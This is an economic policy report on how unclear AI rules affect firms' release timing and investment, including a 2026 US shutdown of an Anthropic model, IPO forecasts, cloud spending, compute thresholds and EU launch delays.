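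OpenAI was affected next. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it launched the model to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes a source who gave Axios the official reason, which was that the model had "Mythos-like" ability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman called the request "bad news". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

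The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) could not establish which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

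### One forecaster's estimate of the damage

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) is the best available measure of how the shutdown affected Anthropic's prospects. The forecasting company had already estimated when Anthropic would go public and what it would be worth 90 days later. It repeated these forecasts on 18 June, while the models were down, and again after the government lifted the controls.

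| FutureSearch's forecast | Before the ban | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of share sale | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the date range | May 2027 | April 2028 | Within 2027 |
| Median value after 90 days | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of the value range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

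The ends of the ranges mark a one-in-ten chance of a later date or a lower value. The ban made the bad outcomes in the forecast worse but hardly moved the medians. The chance of a share sale before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. FutureSearch attributed the small rise in median value to the high price investors had just paid for SpaceX. It didn't change its forecast of Anthropic's revenue, because the company's fast-growing coding product, Claude Code, ran on models the letter didn't cover.

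FutureSearch expected any delay to come from the paperwork. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product. The securities regulator would examine that disclosure closely, and one extra round of questions could push the sale into 2027. If the dispute hardened, Anthropic might choose to wait until it was over.

By Bernanke's bad news principle, this kind of change should make a company hold back investment, but it can fade quickly. The low-end valuation recovered about three quarters of its fall once the controls were gone. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to last because investors now knew the government could impose controls again.

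These estimates come from one forecaster, FutureSearch, and depend on its judgement. It first guessed that Fable 5 would return on 22 July, three weeks later than it did. Its before-and-after comparison also picks up other news, as the SpaceX effect shows.

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the median date in FutureSearch's forecast. According to the Associated Press, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day of trading. That is above the $1.6 trillion top of FutureSearch's range from before the ban, though FutureSearch was forecasting the value in February 2027. The error in its median valuation was several times larger than the $123 billion that the ban cut from the low end of its range, so nobody could isolate the ban's effect on the final price. Investors might have paid even more without the ban.

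A share sale is also an imperfect test of the waiting theory. Building a data centre spends money the company can't recover, whereas selling shares brings money in and passes part of the regulatory risk to the buyers. A company that fears another shutdown could therefore have a reason to sell sooner, at least if buyers fear it less.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic did have to disclose the episode in its prospectus, which described the June controls and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. The prospectus listed possible harm to the company's reputation among customers, employees and investors, whatever the outcome of a particular dispute. It also covered Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using Claude, and the revenue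 Anthropic could lose as a result.

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing, which is roughly 300 pages long. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported the risk that Anthropic's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, found warnings that tighter Western regulation could let companies elsewhere develop and grow faster, and that Washington might stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China.

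Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from shareholders who might later claim that nobody warned them. Anthropic's risk factors are therefore good evidence of which events it thinks are possible, but not of how likely it thinks they are. Unlike most such warnings, the one about the shutdown described something that had already happened.

### Did firms wait, hurry or shrink their plans?

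OpenAI delayed its broad launch by 12 days because officials asked it to, not because it chose to wait for clearer rules. In June the analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" in which developers would think twice before shipping a powerful model, Roytburg reported. There is little sign of one. By late October Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI had released Astra, both discussed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, outsiders can't see launches that companies quietly postpone, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

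The waiting theory predicted roughly this outcome, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Anthropic did so within hours. The withdrawal was costly because customers had started to rely on the model, but Anthropic kept the model and lost only 19 days of sales.

There is also no sign that Anthropic rushed Fable 5 out before the framework existed. It released the model a week after the order, when the agencies still had until August to finish their work, but it had been discussing that work with officials for weeks and had asked the government to help test the safeguards. Releasing early would not have helped, because the June letter applied to models already on sale. Only publishing the weights would have put a model beyond the reach of such a letter, and neither company did that.

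Spending plans didn't visibly shrink. Anthropic's compute commitments kept growing after June, and when it filed its prospectus it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's count. Its growth did slow in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz blamed on weaker models, stronger competition, and customers' dislike of a rule that lets Anthropic keep Fable users' data for 30 days. Anthropic had adopted that rule at launch to help investigate jailbreaks, so a safeguard may have lost it more business than the shutdown did.

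### Did they add safeguards or ask permission first?

Anthropic added a safeguard, a new classifier that targets the technique in Amazon's report. The theory of vague standards would lead us to expect this from a company that has just learned which fault the regulator cares about. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, a developer can't tell from the episode how strong its safeguards need to be.

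Anthropic's safeguards already went further than any US rule required when it launched Fable 5, so uncertainty in June can't explain most of the margin. Developers may even have learned from the episode to be less open. Anthropic had argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and some people thought it had invited the government's response. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company which calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to eventually believe it. A developer that agrees has a reason to publish less about what its models can do, even if it tests them just as thoroughly.

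The biggest change was that both companies involved the government before release. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years, but it now promised them more, and OpenAI showed officials its plans and accepted the limits they set.

A rough calculation, measuring losses in days of sales, suggests why. A developer that asks first loses 12 days, as OpenAI did (though OpenAI lost slightly less, since its 20 partners could already use the model). One that releases first loses nothing if the government leaves the model alone and 19 days if it steps in, so releasing first loses less on average unless the chance of a shutdown is above about 63%. If a public shutdown also drives away customers worth another 20 days of sales, the threshold falls to about 31%.

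Before 12 June no developer had reason to put the chance anywhere near that high, but two weeks later OpenAI did. A longer review would raise the threshold, to about 77% if asking first delayed a release by the full 30 days, which may be why some in the industry had wanted a 14-day review. But the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own tests, so the actual delay could be much shorter than the formal one.

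### De facto licensing or a justified security measure?

Many observers, including critics on the left and the right, concluded that the United States now had de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as if through a permit system, though no law creates one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, which made OpenAI's consent voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that licensing now exists in practice and adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after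 the release and without agreed thresholds.

The administration rejected the description. The order disclaimed licensing, and officials said OpenAI had not needed approval for GPT-5.6 (exploringchatgpt, 2026, *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*). The source who spoke to Axios said the government was not taking a heavier hand in general, only treating the most capable models with care.

The critics have the stronger case for the summer of 2026. Export controls are a licence requirement that officials can impose on a single company by letter. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 to foreign customers until the government dropped the requirement, and OpenAI held back until the government was satisfied. It is harder to judge what has happened to models since August, because the framework is secret. No court has tested whether the Commerce Department may use export law this way, and Anthropic had its models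 back before it needed to go to court.

Supporters of the government's intervention could point out that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as unusually good at hacking, that Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and that attackers could spread a working technique in days. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the company had "refused to fix" the problem. A senior official told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the commerce secretary was "fixing a problem". Even the Center for American Progress conceded that the action might have been legitimate, and Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair process.

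This defence is weakest on the choice of target. If the eight other models could do what Fable 5 did, withdrawing it removed little danger, and it took a tool away from people who use such models to find flaws in their own software. A ban on foreigners also fits the problem badly, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Reviewing models of this strength before release is easier to justify than this letter.

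Some people suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company since February over military use of Claude, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility wasn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with Washington. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which may explain part of that difference.

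Even a justified security measure can leave developers with a permit system whose conditions they can't read. OpenAI and Anthropic can cope by asking officials what they want, and both said they were working with the government on a process for future releases. A smaller developer with an equally capable model may not know that the model is covered until it receives a letter.

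## Have unclear AI rules changed when, where and how much AI firms spend?

The June withdrawal had no visible effect on Anthropic's spending plans, but one company's plans are weak evidence about the industry. If unclear rules were holding back construction, the effect should appear in the budgets of the big cloud companies, which build many of the data centres that frontier developers use.

### Spending through a year of unsettled rules

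Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending had little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

| Company | Third-quarter spending ($bn) | 2026 plan in January ($bn) | 2026 plan in October ($bn) |
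|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

All four companies had higher spending plans in October than in January. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon and Google both expect to spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars that year unless the industry agrees to slow down. Google had already promised $924 billion in future purchases by the end of September.

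The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Caution about regulation is an unlikely reason for the slowdown, because growth in 2023 was exceptional, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT. Newer chips also do more for the money. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

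Frontier developers' own spending has grown even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

### Why didn't unclear rules slow construction?

Expected profit is the simplest explanation, because a company that can sell everything it builds gives up a lot of income by waiting. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown 48% in a year, and Google's had more than doubled.

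Rivalry probably adds to the pressure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". The companies have also kept building at some cost to shareholders. In the year to September, the four had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, though investors were also worried about its search business. Such heavy spending is consistent with a race for customers, but it would also make sense for a company with no rivals if it were confident of future demand.

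The rules also matter less to a cloud company than to a developer, because they apply mainly to model releases. When the government switched off Claude Fable 5, customers could turn to another model that also needed data centres. A cloud company would lose heavily only if a rule restricted every leading model at once, and no government imposed such a rule in 2026.

Spending might still have risen faster under settled rules. Suppose policy uncertainty had doubled, and the four companies had reacted like the average company in Gulen and Ion's study, which cut investment by 8.7%. Without that increase in uncertainty, they would have planned to spend about $800 billion this year instead of about $730 billion. The $70 billion difference is smaller than the $80 billion or more that they added to their plans between January and July, so it would not be visible in the totals.

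### The 10^26 threshold

To detect companies staying under a law's size limit, economists check whether unusually many are just below it and unusually few just above. SB 53's limit is 10^26 training operations, so a cluster of models at, say, 9 × 10^25 would suggest that developers were avoiding the law.

Figures that Kaplan published put most of this year's Claude models below the threshold. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations needs only 10^26. It then falls outside the law, which might look like avoidance even if the developer never thought about the law.

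Other details also count against avoidance. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A developer trying to escape the law would have no reason to stop far short of that threshold. Staying below it wouldn't save much money either, because SB 53's duties are mostly paperwork and its fines of up to $1 million per violation are tiny beside the cost of training a leading model. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so a developer that sells in Europe would face stricter duties there anyway.

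Anthropic has also been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thought the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules.

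Before Kaplan's disclosure, a researcher testing for avoidance of the threshold would have had to use outsiders' estimates, which were too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN thread, had put the early training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks it took much less. The old estimate would have placed models well above the threshold, with no sign of avoidance, while the new one might have placed a suspicious number below it. The researcher couldn't infer motive from either pattern without also knowing what size of model the developer would have trained if there were no threshold.

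Anthropic is only one developer, and it hasn't published a figure for each model. Avoidance is more plausible at a smaller company close to the threshold, where a compliance team is a significant expense. A proposal to lower the threshold tenfold also makes coverage uncertain. A company planning a model of 5 × 10^25 operations is exempt from SB 53 today but might not be by the time it finishes training.

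### Products that reached Europe late

There is better evidence that rules affect the timing of releases. Several large companies have launched AI products in the EU months later than elsewhere, or not at all, and blamed European regulation.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
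| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Llama models that can process images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excludes EU companies | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Apple cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |

Most of these disputes were not about the AI Act. Google's and Meta's mainly concerned privacy law, and Apple's concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open some features to rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5 in Europe and the US on the same day, less than a week after the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect.

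The Apple case comes closest to a controlled comparison. The Digital Markets Act covers Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024 if they set it to US English, but had to wait five more months to use it on an iPhone. Because the company, the feature and the customers were the same, the law probably caused the delay. It is less clear that Apple was waiting for information. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that the feature would disable competition, and a company might also withhold a popular product to put pressure on regulators.

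Meta's behaviour fits the waiting theory better. A company can't easily remove someone's posts from a model already trained on them, so an adverse ruling could be expensive. Meta paused its European training plans in June 2024. That December, the EU's privacy regulators issued an opinion on how existing law applied to AI models, and in April 2025 Meta cited the opinion when it announced that it would go ahead. The law itself hadn't changed, so this looks like a delay that ended when the uncertainty shrank. Meta had also been negotiating with the Irish regulator during the pause, so the opinion may not be the only reason it went ahead.

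These are well-known cases, and nobody seems to have counted all the AI products that arrived in Europe on time. Companies also launch late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to support more languages. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought its features to European iPhones.

Not every delay has to do with the law. Nesov mentions a large training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, and links to an essay by Dario Amodei on the company's voluntary steps to slow the frontier. If those steps explain the delay, Anthropic held back because of the technology's risks, and an outsider who saw only the new date could easily have mistaken this for caution about regulation.

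### Who gained when Europe postponed its rules?

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028.

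The postponement gave frontier developers little direct benefit, because the duties on general-purpose models still applied from their original dates. It mostly helped companies that sell or use high-risk systems, especially those that had done nothing to prepare.

Companies that prepared on time lost slightly compared with those that waited. If a company spent €10 million to be ready for August 2026, delaying that spending by 16 months would have saved it about €1.2 million at a 10% discount rate. The company will lose more if the final standards require different tests. But it can offer cautious customers a product that already meets the rules, and its staff know how to do the compliance work.

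The larger cost may come at the next deadline. Suppose the company would lose €5 million in fines and sales if it were unprepared when a deadline held. It should then prepare on time unless it thinks the chance of another 16-month postponement is above about 81%. A company that has just seen one deadline slip will estimate that chance higher than before, and if enough companies count on a delay, lawmakers will have a stronger reason to grant one.

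Postponement also gives companies more time to release high-risk systems before the duties begin. The Act exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their makers later change the design significantly (public authorities get extra time instead of a lasting exemption). In DLA Piper's *A 360° VIEW*, a survey of 975 investors, AI developers and users for the first half of 2026, 70% predicted a race to secure investment and deploy products before lawmakers set the new dates. The law firm didn't report whether the race happened.

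### Have companies moved?

Two thirds of the leaders in the same survey believed that regulatory burden and uncertainty in Europe were pushing AI capital, talent and innovation towards Asia and the United States. The question combined burden with uncertainty, so the result can't be attributed to uncertainty alone. And 76% said they were clear about how the AI Act applied to their own business.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States would probably have led under any European rules, because the largest cloud companies are American and electricity is expensive in Europe. Regulation has affected China's share much more clearly, because US export controls have stopped China from buying the best chips. That is the effect of a ban rather than of unclear rules, though repeated changes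 to the controls have also made supply hard to predict.

Frontier developers show little sign of a general retreat from the EU. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after its duties under the AI Act began, and OpenAI has also opened offices in both cities. Companies open sales offices near their customers, however, so this is weak evidence about where they prefer to do research or build data centres.

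Local limits on building have moved data centres more visibly. Singapore paused new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and by the time it started approving them again in 2022, many operators were looking to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Ireland's grid operator has restricted new connections around Dublin. In 2022 Meta dropped plans for a huge data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after strong local and political opposition. These limits are about power, land and water, so they would apply to data centres whether or not they were used for AI.

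A local vote resembles the vote in the data-centre example, except that the developer can apply in several places at once. If each of three counties has an even chance of approving a project, and their decisions are independent, the developer has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one approval, so it doesn't need to wait for any particular county. Uncertainty about local permission may therefore lead developers to file more applications and build in more scattered places, without much reducing the total amount they build. A company can't avoid a national rule by moving to another county, although it can still look abroad.

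### Share prices and annual reports

If investors worry about unclear AI policy, they should pay less for shares that do badly when policy becomes less clear. Those shares would then offer higher average returns, and the companies would pay more to raise money. Two studies of US share prices found patterns like this.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of four kinds of AI-risk news. It then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure. Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to returns. After adjustment for standard risks, shares that rose most with it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more a month (roughly 6 to 7 points a year) than those that rose least.

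Despite its name, the misinformation measure peaked mainly with policy news, such as the passage of the AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments. Shen suggests that policy became clearer at these peaks, and notes that the companies most exposed to the measure also tended to invest more. This interpretation is plausible, but Shen reached it after seeing which measure mattered. Heavy coverage of a law can also mean that people are fighting over it, in which case policy may be getting less clear.

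In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025), Kris Shen measured how much managers and analysts talked about AI on companies' earnings calls. When the portfolios gave large companies more weight, shares of the companies that talked most about AI returned 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points more a month than shares of those that talked least. When every company counted equally, shares of the companies that talked most returned less. Shen argues that investors see mostly opportunity in small companies and mostly regulatory risk in large ones.

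Kris Shen also looked at President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Over the next ten trading days, companies that talked a lot about AI did 1.84% worse than companies that talked little about it, and the gap narrowed when Shen left out large companies. The order may have made the future less certain, but it also signaled more regulation, which is bad news in itself. The higher returns for large companies may simply have come from AI succeeding beyond most people's expectations during the sample period, 2009 to 2024.

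Neither study tests frontier developers separately. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, after both samples end, and OpenAI's don't trade publicly.

Annual reports are a poorer guide to behaviour. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 filings by US public companies and found that the share of companies listing AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Companies cited legal and competitive risks most often, but many of the warnings were generic. About a quarter of companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of these may face a real threat from competitors that use AI, while others may have copied standard legal language. The study shows that companies have become more aware of AI risk, or more careful to disclose it, but not that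 they have changed their spending.

### Companies that use AI

Companies that buy AI are much more likely than developers to say they are waiting to invest. The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East, and 69% said they were delaying important AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation (Jones, *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*, Scottish Legal News, November 2024).

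Despite those headlines, the question was about an expected increase in regulation, which partly means stricter rules. A company that expects a costly rule might hold back even if it knew every detail. Dentons also inferred a years-long pause from companies' plans to spend much more in three years than in the next one, but a growing company with no fear of regulation would plan the same thing. And 63% of those surveyed had no formal AI plan, so some may have had little to delay.

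IT Brief UK's *UK chief executives make AI priority but delay plans* (2026) reported a newer survey that covered uncertainty directly, a Harris Poll of 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries, carried out for the software company Dataiku. In the UK, 51% said that unclear rules had made them put off AI projects, up from 26% the year before. The UK has no general AI law, so its companies may be unsure whether one will come. The survey counts a postponed chatbot the same as a cancelled programme, so it doesn't measure how much money companies held back.

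Dentons sells legal advice and Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, so both benefit if companies believe they need help with regulation. Managers may also prefer blaming regulators to admitting doubts about whether a project will make money. In the same Harris Poll, 77% of the UK chief executives were more worried about spending too much on AI than too little.

Even if the rules were clear, buyers would have a reason to wait, because next year's models will be better. In Tewari's model, a system installed today captures only part of any later improvement in AI. Leaving aside what a company learns by using the system, faster progress favours waiting whenever the chance that adopting later will be profitable exceeds the share of the improvement that today's system would capture. For example, a company gains more from waiting as progress speeds up if it has a 90% chance of profiting from adoption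 next year and today's system would capture only 30% of the improvement. Tewari also cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that companies whose staff were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after ChatGPT's launch. They attributed the cuts to uncertainty and the value of waiting.

Waiting usually hurts AI buyers less than developers. A bank that puts off an AI project for a year can buy a better product from the same supplier later, while a developer that puts off buying chips may lose them to a competitor. As long as demand exceeds supply, a bank's delay only moves another customer up the queue, and the cloud company builds as much as before. If the shortage ended, buyers' hesitation would start to reduce developers' revenue, and uncertainty about rules for users could then slow data centre construction.

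### What a convincing test would need

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of unclear rules is that demand for AI, chip supply, electricity and competition were all changing along with the rules. A good test would need an event that made a rule clearer without making it stricter or looser, and a group of companies or projects that the event didn't affect. Europe's postponement fails the first condition because it settled the dates but also cut costs in the short run, so spending on high-risk systems could rise afterwards for either reason. The privacy regulators' opinion of December 2024 is closer to a good test. Researchers could compare AI products that depend on Europeans' personal data with products that don't, before and after the opinion, across many companies.

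Researchers studying construction would learn more from individual data-centre projects than from companies, because there are hundreds of projects and only a few big builders. They would need the date each company committed its money, since spending in any quarter reflects decisions made a year or more earlier. They would also need to include projects that companies considered and dropped, which rarely become public. To study the training threshold, they would need developers to reveal how much compute each model used, and preferably what they had planned before the law passed.

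A final court ruling on whether the federal government can override California's AI law would be a better test than most of how uncertainty affects spending, because it would settle which rules apply without rewriting them. But it would affect all American frontier developers on the same day, leaving researchers with almost no unaffected firms to compare them with.

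## Can governments stay flexible without making firms wait or rush?

Firms could plan more easily if governments settled AI rules early, but a government that decides early may choose the wrong rule. A legislature that waits keeps a real option of its own, because it can still pass, change or drop the law once it knows more. But in the data-centre example, postponing the vote by a year costs a developer that waits for it about $270 million. If a rival forces the developer to build before the vote, the delay costs it $2 billion on average, because it can no longer drop the project after a bad result.

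Congress has kept its options open. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The drafts also differ a great deal. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the government stop model releases.

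### When should a government wait?

Suppose a strict rule would cost the economy $10 billion. There is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the rule would prevent $30 billion of harm. Adopting the rule now gains $5 billion on average. If the government waits until it knows whether the technology is dangerous, it avoids paying for a useless rule, but the harm may strike first. Leaving out discounting, waiting is better if

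chance that the rule proves unnecessary × its cost > chance that harm strikes first × the net benefit lost.

The left side is $5 billion and the net benefit lost is $20 billion, so the government should wait unless the chance that harm strikes first is above 25%. If the possible harm were $300 billion, the limit would fall to about 1.7%. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly finds that waiting can be best in climate policy if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but not if learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

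In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart argues that governments can safely wait because they already have many tools, including consumer-protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. For existential risks, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. But many of these tools rely on vague standards, which can lead firms to do far more or far less than a court would require. And detection helps only if officials notice the danger while they can still stop it.

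Gibson and Tang start from the same comparison with real options but favor the opposite approach. Because the harm could be near-existential, they advise policymakers to err on the side of caution, then monitor the results and reopen decisions as evidence arrives. Their advice works only if governments do reopen decisions, and Congress passes few laws of any kind.

### Preparing to regulate

A government can also prepare while it waits. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They want developers to report safety information to officials. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, better-funded government testing and faster hiring of experts. All of this takes years to build, so a government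 that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends similar preparation because experts may go on disagreeing about AI until events show who is right.

The burden on firms would be small. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months.

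By the bad news principle, preparation encourages early investment mainly by making the worst rule less harsh, though firms still don't know what the eventual rule will be. Winter and Bullock expect this effect because a well-informed government has less need to overreact. They also accept that officials with new powers might use them too soon. Suppose preparation raised the data centre's value under the strict rule from $6 billion to $8 billion, but also raised the chance of that rule from 50% to 60%. The advantage of waiting would still fall, from $1.73 billion to $0.98 billion.

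Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can abuse them. But two months after their essay appeared, the Commerce Department used an existing law to withdraw Anthropic's models, so keeping new powers narrow doesn't protect developers from laws already in force.

### The case for firm rules now

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability "creates paralysis". He also argues that a country gains little by dropping safety rules to get ahead, because the lead doesn't last. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the United States has attracted most of the world's AI computing power without a federal law on frontier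 models. He acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation helps innovation concerns environmental rules.

Racing between developers is a stronger reason to act early, because waiting for better information delays the common rule that would slow them all at once. OpenAI has described a "closing window to establish durable safeguards" before powerful models spread. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that Pachocki's proposal would replace voluntary promises with common requirements for when companies can keep scaling up.

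### Six ways to design a rule

Governments can choose designs that give firms some certainty without fixing every detail. The table shows the effects that the theory predicts.

| Design | Waiting | Rushing | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that start at a stated capability | Less for firms far below the level | Little, because building early doesn't avoid the duty | Some firms stay just below the level |
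| Reviews on fixed dates | Less after a review, more before the next | More before a review if existing assets stay exempt | Little change |
| Safe harbour for firms that follow a published standard | Less | Little change | Firms move up or down to the standard |
| Exemption only for assets older than the proposal | More | Less once the proposal is public | Little change |
| Penalties that rise in steps | Less | Little change | Smaller, but fewer firms give up |
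| Published reasons for individual orders | Less | Little change | Firms concentrate on the faults named |

Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules, such as a duty that starts when a model reaches a stated level of hacking ability. Developers can test for that themselves, but the trigger is hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous. Training compute, the usual substitute, is hard to define because lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Developers could use any ambiguity to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A company knows its budget in advance and can't escape the rule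 by making one model smaller.

A promise not to change a rule before a scheduled review helps most with assets that earn their money quickly. At a 10% discount rate, a three-year promise covers about 74% of the value of a chip whose earnings fall by 30% a year, but only about 25% of the value of a site that earns a constant amount forever. As with a vote, waiting for the review is worthwhile only when it is near. Reviews every three years could therefore bring a burst of building after each one and a lull before the next.

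A safe harbour protects a firm from penalties if it follows a published standard. In the worked example of vague standards, the firm stayed at a safety level of 30 when the standard could be anywhere from 25 to 75, at an expected cost of 36. It would accept any safe harbour below 66. When the range was 40 to 60, the firm chose 60, and it would drop to any lower level the harbour allowed. A harbour at 50 would therefore raise the firm's safety level by 20 under the wider range but lower it by 10 under the narrower one.

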